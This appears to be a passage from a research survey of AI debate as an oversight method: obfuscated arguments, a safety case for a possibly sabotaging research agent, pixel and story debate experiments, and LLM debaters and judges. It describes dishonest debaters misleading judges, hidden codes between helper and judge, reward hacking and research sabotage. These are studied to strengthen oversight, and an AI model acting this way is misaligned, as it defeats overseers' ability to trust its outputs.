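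The count includes both the questions the judge asks people and the questions Bob asks a model of human judgement. It therefore doesn't contradict the doubly-efficient result, in which the judge asks one person one question and Bob simulates the answers to the rest.

Li, Xun and colleagues see two possible ways around the bound. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their rules ignore. The other is to open the black box, since theorists have much stronger methods for checking computations they can inspect. But using those methods here would mean reading the "code" behind human judgement, which Li, Xun and colleagues think implausible.

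### Whether this solves obfuscated arguments

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" made the paper's title a little misleading. Irving replied, "I agree with this!"

Barnes said she had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled, since the judge could ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting long honest arguments. She didn't think the 2025 rules solved the examples she and Christiano had originally given.

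Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, asked why she wasn't more impressed, since he expected the result to change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. He thought the practical value of debate depended on how much it would cost to train models this way. To test how often stable arguments exist, he suggested using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

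Barnes saw two reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They may be hard to construct, or honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument for what they know. But she thought it was easy to find exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations.

She also hoped for rules that would distinguish arguments in which the debaters could locate any flaw from those in which they couldn't. For example, mathematicians can quickly spot a false lemma in a proof that a primality test works, but not the false range in Alice's argument about RSA-2048. The 2026 rules don't make this distinction. Bob rejects any argument that is too sensitive, even if both debaters know that every step is right.

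Another commenter asked which claims might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that an argument must be both stable and compact, and that debaters often have to give up some of one to gain the other. What matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals which debater is lying. She called the 2025 definition of stability "pretty strong" because it excluded every argument in which errors add up, including any proof that fails if one step is wrong.

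Irving listed three requirements: stability, compactness and provability by Alice, which means she can answer her own sub-claims correctly. Without provability, debaters could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form with plenty of independent evidence, but nobody would know what the evidence showed.

The corrected definition of stability no longer excludes proofs, but it doesn't help much with them. If Alice repeatedly splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half, both halves must be right each time, so ρ is 2. After ten splits, ρᵈ is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and Bob's chance of reaching a single bad step is the same as if he picked a step at random.

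### The safety case that depends on a solution

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Training by debate is supposed to keep the agent's error rate low enough that it can't do serious harm.

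They compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge each branch. They assume that this process would find the truth if anyone could run it. A developer then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers, and that small errors don't make those answers false.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part because a debate might miss a flaw that exploring every branch would expose. Buhl and colleagues list the absence of such arguments as a key assumption and leave a place for a proof. They published the sketch in May 2025, before Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the prover-estimator rules. In a version for an online forum, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Buhl and colleagues worked, also listed a "solution to obfuscated arguments" as one of the sketch's ingredients.

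The second part requires stability. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for this part blank because they didn't yet know how to support it. The 2025 and 2026 proofs don't provide that evidence, because both assume that honest debaters have stable arguments. UK AISI listed two questions for experiments: whether stability is a real problem, and whether obfuscated arguments actually appear.

Buhl and colleagues also warned that a debater could use a term in different senses in different sub-claims, as in the debate about "the iceberg". Cross-examination can catch this, but the prover-estimator rules can't. Buhl and colleagues hoped that later rules would combine the two.

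## Image experiments in which debaters choose what the judge sees

Experiments are needed to test whether honest debaters do win, because proofs can show only that they are able to win under certain rules. Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment for their 2018 paper, using images instead of words. The debaters saw a whole image, and the judge saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed.

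### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of white handwritten digits on a black background. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel and couldn't alter what it showed. After four or six pixels, the judge scored both digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won. The players were search programs rather than trained models, and before each move they ran 10,000 simulated continuations, using the judge to score the outcomes. The results therefore approximate what very strong debaters would do.

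The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Both results were much better than with random pixels, even though the liar chose half of the evidence.

The comparison with the 59.4% is fair to the liar, even though the judge only had to compare two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies on every image and counted the liar as the winner if any of them worked. If the judge had seen the same random pixels in all nine games, the honest player would have won only when the true digit scored highest of all ten, which is the same test they used to measure the 59.4%.

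When they announced the work, Irving and colleagues suggested that the result arose because an image is more likely to contain pixels that give convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game, the liar claimed that an image of a 5 was a 6 and revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share. The honest player then revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

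### Why the liar has to name a digit first

Irving and colleagues also ran the game without precommitment. In that version, the judge picked the most likely of all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table shows how often the honest player won.

| Pixels | Who moved first | Liar could switch digits | Liar had to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
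| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance raised the judge's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Without precommitment, a liar who had been arguing for a 6 could switch to an 8 when the honest player revealed pixels in the top right corner. The honest player therefore needed one plan that worked against all nine lies, instead of a different plan for each. Such a plan is especially hard to find with four pixels, because the honest player reveals only two of them.

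Moving second was an advantage because the second player could respond to the first player's last pixel. With four pixels, the honest player gained 17.4 points by moving second when the liar could switch, but only 2.9 when the liar had to commit. This experiment inspired Kovařík and Carey's model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning that a debate isn't tracking the truth. But some of the effect may have come from limited search. In a 2019 replication, the second player's advantage mostly disappeared once the players searched enough continuations.

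### The lies that survived

Liars who had to commit still won 11.1% of the games with six pixels. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. An 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 does, so pixels from the 5 usually fit an 8 too. The best way to refute the claim that a 5 is an 8 would be to show one black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the players could reveal only non-black pixels. A debate about a long document could go wrong in the same way if debaters could quote passages but had no way to show that something was missing.

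### A remake with a one-sided comparison

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether the judge needed two opposing players. A remake published in August 2026 added consultancy, in which a single player argues unopposed for an answer.

The remake used three collections of images: MNIST, small pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs of things like animals and vehicles. Each collection also had a "whitened" version, altered so that simple statistics such as average brightness no longer indicated what the image showed. The researcher divided every image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four.

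Nobody had to lie in this version, which makes it closer to the original proposal, in which debaters choose their own sides. The consultant named an answer and revealed four cells, choosing both to make the judge as confident as possible in that answer. In a debate, a proposer named an answer and revealed two cells, and a critic revealed two cells to lower the judge's confidence in that answer. The main measure was how often the consultant's or proposer's best choice was to name the true answer.

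The judge in the first set of tests was trained on random cells and then frozen. The players searched every possible move. To vary their strength, the researcher made them choose at random from their best few options, or from all of them. The weakest consultant revealed random cells and named the answer that scored highest on average across all 58,905 possible selections of four cells.

The table shows how often each player named the true answer. The debates in the last column had four turns, with one cell revealed per turn.

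| Images | Weakest consultant | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant got stronger, the judge's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points. The judge had been trained on random cells, and a strong consultant could find the rare selections that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy changed much less under debate, because a critic could usually counter such a selection by adding two cells of its own.

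These results also test the idea that images contain more convincing evidence for the truth than for lies. The idea holds for the ordinary digits that Irving and colleagues used, but not for some other images. The strongest consultant always picks the four most convincing cells in an image, whatever answer they support. Those cells supported the truth for about 90% of the ordinary digits, but for only half of the whitened clothing images and less than a third of the whitened photographs.

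Debate beat the strongest consultant on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But equally matched debaters of any strength never beat the weakest consultant by more than 2.9 points. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a post from earlier in 2026, had used the same 36-cell game on MNIST and reported about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy. The later figures suggest that more than half of that gap came from consultancy doing worse as the consultant got stronger.

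But the weakest consultant is a hard baseline to beat. A judge who sees one random selection of cells recognises only 60.6% of the digits. Averaging over every selection raises this to 93.5%, because the mistakes largely cancel out and the average draws on the whole image. The remake's author doubts that this would work elsewhere, since random lines from a book, for example, would rarely help anyone answer a specific question about it.

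### When the judge learns from the debates

In a second set of tests, the researcher adjusted the judge towards the true answer after each game, while the players adapted to the judge. This was done so that the judge could learn how players select evidence and become harder to mislead.

Irving and colleagues had deliberately avoided training the judge and players together. They argued that this would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it requires knowing the truth during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows it. The remake had a different aim. In theory, debate helps a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power, so if it helps only a judge who is easy to fool, it is working for some other reason.

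When trained judges could see the proposer's answer, debate no longer did better than the consultant. On digits, the consultant named the true answer 94.4% of the time, and debaters who each revealed two cells at once did so 93.4% to 94.1% of the time. On whitened clothing, the figures were 75.5% for the consultant and 75.4% to 76.2% for the debaters. Debates with four turns did 5.5 to 10 points worse, and the author had no clear explanation. The judges had learned mostly to believe the answer they were given, but they still penalised lies exposed by the cells often enough to discourage lying.

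The author concludes that the critic mainly stopped the proposer from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. It didn't give the judge the extra power that the PSPACE theorem describes. If it had, a well-trained judge should have benefited too.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Searching every move against a changing judge would have taken too long, so the players considered 1,296 possibilities per image. That covered 2.2% of the consultant's options but only 0.37% of the possible two-turn debates and 0.09% of the four-turn ones, so the debaters may have missed their best moves more often than the consultant did. The judge also saw very little evidence in total, and the critic's choices took up half of it.

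Protecting a judge from exploitation would still be valuable. Developers can't train human judges on the right answers to questions nobody can answer, so people may resemble the frozen judge more than the trained one. Language models also learn to exploit whatever judges them, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

Precommitment backfired in one version of the remake. The critic had to name an answer too, and its payoff was the judge's score for that answer minus the score for the proposer's. When the proposer's answer was strong, the critic's best choice was to name the same one. The difference was then zero whatever the cells showed, so neither player had any reason to reveal useful ones. On digits, when the judge couldn't see the players' answers, its accuracy fell to about 58%, no better than with random cells. Accuracy rose to 87.8% in two-turn debates when the critic could wait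 until all the cells were visible before naming its answer. Irving and colleagues' original rules also allow both debaters to give the same answer, so they could have the same problem.

### What honest pixels leave out

In all these games, the players could mislead the judge only by choosing which true things to show. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows that true evidence can also become a code. Suppose a helper reveals part of each picture to help a judge decide whether it shows a boat or an island, and both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. The helper can reveal sea for every boat and sky for every island. Once the judge learns the code, it is always right, but someone who doesn't know the code can't tell from a patch of sea whether the picture shows a boat.

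An opponent can break this code by revealing the sky in a picture of a boat. To test this, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a system on census data to accept only men, and penalised the helper for revealing a person's sex. Without an opponent, the helper signalled the person's sex by revealing education for men and working hours for women. When the judge also had to resist an opponent, the helper either revealed the person's sex despite the penalty or, with a larger penalty, could no longer get the judge to discriminate reliably.

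Their method makes the judge assess each player's evidence separately. In a debate, the judge sees both players' evidence together, and they give an example in which a code between the helper and the judge still works. Each item is an odd number followed by an even number one higher or one lower, such as (3, 4) or (3, 2), and the judge has to say which. Seeing only the 3 isn't enough, because 4 or 2 could follow. But suppose the helper always reveals the smaller number and the judge always assumes the largest pair that fits. For (3, 4), the helper reveals 3 and the judge correctly chooses (3, 4). The opponent can only repeat the 3 or reveal the 4, and neither changes the verdict. So a judge that learns alongside the debaters can reach perfect accuracy using evidence that is uninformative on its own. The 2018 judge couldn't have learned such a code because it was frozen.

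The image games test only part of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The pixels shown to the judge are always real, so the judge can misread them but never has to decide whether a statement is true. Refutations are also easy to find, because a computer can search a game of four or six moves very thoroughly, and the games have no equivalent of obfuscated arguments.

Irving and colleagues described their experiment as replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". The remake's author points out that this may remove the main benefit of arguing, which is to help a judge who has the evidence but can't do all the reasoning. A judge with unlimited computing power who could see only four cells wouldn't need arguments, because it could work out for itself everything the debaters might say about them.

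The author let players attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal form of argument. The judge used the signals, but its accuracy barely changed, because the players mostly used them to repeat the proposer's answer. Irving and colleagues also built a game in which people debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Players can say anything, and only the pixels they reveal have to be true.

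## Debates judged by people

### Cat or dog, with one pixel each

In the cat-or-dog game, people play both debaters and the judge. Irving and colleagues show the two debaters a photograph of a cat or a dog and hide it from the judge. The debaters can say anything, and they can draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. The rules require one debater to lie, because two people left to choose might both tell the truth.

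Revealing one pixel can settle a dispute about colour, even though it shows very little of the photograph. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal a pixel, the judge can assume she is right, so Alice can make dozens of true claims about colours without using her own pixel.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, so he can't agree that it's an eye. He can't deny that it's green either, because Alice could reveal the pixel. He says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain why those parts aren't green without contradicting his claim about grass. Alice only has to describe what she sees, and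 each detail Bob adds gives her something else to compare with the picture. When he can't think of a plausible answer, she reveals the pixel and wins.

Irving and colleagues found that the honest player usually won, though they played the game informally and reported no counts. They wrote in their 2018 announcement that they usually limited how often the judge could ask for information, "to make it fair to the liar". Inventing a detailed lie is hard, and a judge who kept asking questions would have made it harder.

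The limit means that the game probably understated the honest player's advantage. But some of that advantage may have arisen because people find it hard to improvise. A language model might be able to invent a consistent description of a dog on a lawn much more easily.

Irving and colleagues accepted that someone could trust debate to settle questions about cats and dogs but still doubt it for moral questions. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which proposes studying the human side of the claim through experiments on people. Whether a judge recognises a refutation depends on how people reason, and researchers could study that before AI systems were able to debate.

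### Stories the judge hasn't read

To test debate, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but whose answers the researchers know. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual solution, which is to ask about a long story that the judge hasn't read. Someone who has read the story counts as an expert, and the judge counts as a non-expert. Debate works to the extent that it raises the judge's accuracy toward the expert's.

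The first results were negative. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published them in 2022 in two papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. With only one or two turns, debaters have little chance to answer objections, and the judge has little chance to see which ones hold up.

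In 2023, Michael and colleagues tried longer debates with more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters in length. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

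One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

To reward both accuracy and speed, judges were scored on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. For a judge who assigned the right answer 80%, another round was worthwhile only if it would raise that to at least about 83%. Without the penalty, debates could have continued until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

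In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a consultancy, the judge questioned one person, who had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Debates were also about a third shorter, and judges needed 61% as much quoted text. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months into a study that ran from February to August. When they used GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, they found no difference between the two methods.

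Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they held back each speech until both were ready to keep judges from identifying the liar by the delay. This is some of the most direct evidence that lying takes more work than telling the truth, but they don't report how long the speeches took to write, and the debaters were again human.

### Why liars won 16% of the debates

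In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The debater could read the whole story, which contained the needed material, but didn't find it or didn't use it. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides. When judges stopped right after changing sides, neither debater could answer the reasoning behind the final decision.

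More practice could reduce both kinds of mistake in debate. But in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from them, and a more skilled consultant would do this better. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as debaters and consultants become more capable. Their results comparing people with GPT-4 were consistent with this.

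*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and kept the hidden stories and verified quotations. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The 2018 claim predicts this, since extra skill should help the honest side more than the liar.

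Of the 21 judges, 16 answered a survey afterwards. According to Khan and colleagues, 75% of them found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and none said they usually decided after the first round. 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### What a verified quotation adds

A verified quotation can be a short proof that a claim about a story is false. If a liar says that the captain never left the ship, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which the captain steps ashore. The judge doesn't have to search the story or decide whom to trust, and the liar can't deny that the sentence is there. The story is about 5,000 words long, so the honest debater can find the sentence by reading it.

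Michael and colleagues used only questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle the debate. Liars could also quote the story, and could mislead the judge with a genuine sentence by leaving out the one after it, but the opponent could then quote the missing sentence.

Hiding the text from the judge makes it much easier to meet two of the conditions under which lying is harder than refuting a lie: flaws are easy to find, and the judge can confirm them. As in the image games, the debaters know more than the judge but don't necessarily reason any better.

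Judges of invented stories also have no reason to favour either answer, whereas people already have an opinion on many important questions. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges gave each answer between a 45% and a 55% chance before 91% of the debates.

### Judges who already had an opinion

Irving and colleagues (2018) worried that if one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on such judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From a pool of 650 people, they recruited 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it.

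The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. People who accept the consensus on masks can easily get this claim wrong because it sounds like an argument against masks. Each judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, and answered again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, averaging about 11 minutes each.

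Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The abstract gives figures of 15.2 points for judges who accepted the consensus and 4.7 for sceptics. These are the final gaps between debate and consultancy, not improvements from debate. Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven points. Consultancy lowered it by about seven points among judges who accepted the consensus and raised it by five among sceptics, so the final gap among sceptics was small and not statistically significant.

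Rahman and colleagues also report judges' accuracy separately for cases where the consultant was right and cases where it was wrong. Combining their counts shows how adding an opponent affects that accuracy.

| Who argued | Judges who ended with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Consultant defending the true answer | 84% |
| Consultant defending the false answer | 37% |
| Debaters on both sides | 70% |

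Even when nobody argued against the consultant, judges accepted true answers more often than false ones (84% versus 63%). Adding an opponent cut the acceptance of false answers by 33 points, to 30%. But it also cut the acceptance of true answers by 14 points, since spurious objections can turn judges against an honest debater they would otherwise have believed.

Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the tactics in the sessions. Debaters mostly presented conflicting evidence and rarely used stories or appeals to emotion. So judges who sided with the liar were probably misled more often by arguments about evidence than by emotional ones.

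### Confident judges were harder to correct

The strength of a judge's first opinion mattered. The table shows how often judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates changed their answers.

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| 40% to 70% | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Above 70% | 33.3% | 13.1% |

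At every level of confidence, judges who started out wrong were more likely to switch to the right answer after a debate than judges who started out right were to switch to the wrong one. But two-thirds of the judges who were confident and wrong stayed wrong after a debate. Consultancy corrected slightly more of them, 41.9%, though the difference could be chance. It was much worse at keeping judges who started out right on the right answer. Among the least confident of them, 40.7% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 11.8% in debates.

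Judges were overconfident after both methods. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

### People and AI models judging the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger experiment, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wanted topics on which people had weaker opinions than on COVID-19, so they wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

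Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than in debate.

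These figures make debate look better than it was, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. Its final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is also too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Two other groups provide more evidence, because they read the same kind of debate and answered before a group discussion. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 167 people who began with the wrong answer, 58 (35%) corrected it, while 25 of the 157 who began with the right answer (16%) abandoned it.

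Carro and colleagues had also asked people about the general subject, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the correct general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong one. More than half of the second group still chose the false statement after reading a refutation of it.

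One of the debates suggests why. The honest debater argued that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, noting that Concorde entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Concorde is a short and sufficient counterexample, but the experiment's rules forbade judges from looking anything up, so a judge who doubted that supersonic airliners had ever existed could not check which debater was right. In debates with verified quotations, the honest side won more than 80% of the time. Other differences between the studies, such as the questions, the length of the debates and the judges' training, may explain part of the gap.

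Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate didn't improve the groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

When AI models judged the debates, the results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debates had little room to improve their results.

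To make the models start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. Under this instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The comparison with people is weak here because the people were actually mistaken, while the models had been told to hold a belief and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

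In one follow-up, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the debates. A judge outnumbered by the other two gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is weak evidence against the claim, because judges in a discussion aren't rewarded for exposing a flaw and may follow the majority. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

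### Lies too long for these experiments

The debaters in all these experiments could write whatever they liked within a length limit. Barnes and colleagues found in their physics debates that this freedom let liars avoid giving clear answers. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the format's weaknesses in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

The length limits also restricted the liars. A debater with three turns of 100 words can't hide five errors in a thousand-step argument, and a question about a short story rarely calls for an argument that long. Irving wrote in an online comment that later oversight experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. Irving hoped to see more debate experiments with people and new sets of questions designed to bring out such arguments.

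## Language models as debaters, critics and judges

When language models play every part in a debate, researchers can run thousands of debates and choose how capable each debater and the judge are. Most of these experiments use existing models that haven't been trained to win debates, so they show how well models lie, find flaws and judge without that training.

### Arguing against a belief

If lying is hard, a model should argue less persuasively for a claim it believes is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They treated a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer consistently. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 300 questions five times each, then answered reworded versions. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent,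 which left 145. They admit that consistency is a fairly weak test of belief.

The models then debated in pairs, with each model defending both sides of every question and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Carro and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the results, and all four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. They plot the differences but don't give figures for them. In debates where the sides took turns, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and much larger for GPT-4o.

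The judge's own opinions may explain much of this advantage. Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, even though the debaters varied. Many of the questions also have an answer most people would find obvious, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. A model that defends the trainer is probably arguing against the judge's view as well as its own, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

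Carro and colleagues found contrary evidence when they had GPT-5 compare arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they aren't sure that this applies to AI.

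The models also chose sides to please the judge. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model, the model often defended the judge's view instead of its own, but it rarely switched when it knew nothing about the judge. A debater that chooses its answer this way may begin the debate defending a falsehood the judge already believes.

Debaters may benefit from defending the truth even when they don't believe it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who argued for a true answer succeeded 57% of the time if they had first answered the question wrong and 55% if they had answered it right. In one experiment, arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped people, so the advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive.

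In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debaters on questions with known answers and found that every one had a higher rating when defending the right answer. The advantage was slightly larger for more skilled debaters when only the debaters could read the source text, but showed no clear trend when the judge had the same information. Developers had trained these models, and those that Carro and colleagues tested, to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse liars.

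### Better critics and better answers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI studied whether critics can keep up with the models they criticise. They trained models to criticise short summaries, and asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to spot. Readers working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, slightly less often than the *BMJ*'s reviewers found each planted error. Readers who saw eight criticisms from a model found it 45% of the time. In the rough model from the first section, with *j* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.3, that increase would raise the advantage of telling the truth from 0.16 to 0.27.

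Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85% of the summaries from the weakest models, but in fewer than 70% of those from the best. Even so, the larger models were more likely to produce a helpful criticism of their own flawed summaries. Their ability to find flaws grew faster than their ability to avoid them, which is what debate needs. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would continue if developers used reinforcement learning to improve both the writer and the critic.

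They also found that a model can sometimes detect a bad answer without being able to identify the flaw. They had a model write two answers to a question, then tested two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers and people rated how serious the criticisms were. The first method chose better summaries, and larger models didn't close the gap. The second worked better for adding numbers and answering questions about a passage. A debater who can detect a bad summary but can't name the flaw is in the same position as Alice with her photographs of moles.

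### Locating a known error

*FindTheFlaws* tests this difference on harder material. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts have marked the errors. A model classifies a solution as correct or incorrect, then describes any error it finds. Another model checks whether the description matches the expert's.

The table shows the best score any model achieved. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model identified correct solutions, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages.

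| Material | Telling correct solutions from flawed ones (F1) | Best model found the known error | Human expert found the known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | Not tested |
| Questions about theorems | 0.87 | 87% | Not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | Not tested | 40% | 26% |

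The paper appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. Also, some apparent misses are disagreements about where an error begins. Even when o3 could see both the correct and the flawed version of a science solution, it agreed with the expert about the first error only 79% of the time.

Models had the most trouble finding the flaws in bad arguments for true conclusions. A critic who knows that a conclusion is false can infer that the argument for it contains a mistake, but has no such clue when the conclusion is true. This favours honest debaters, who normally attack false conclusions. But nobody had trained a model to hide these errors from an equally able opponent, so the scores don't measure how often a critic would find a skilled liar's mistake.

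### Whether the judge does better with a debate

A critic who finds a flaw still has to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and weaker or equally able models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every type of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

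When only the debaters could read an article, most judges did better with a debate than alone. They did better still if they could read the article themselves. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped slightly or not at all. If the judge was as capable as the debaters, it did worse after a debate than alone.

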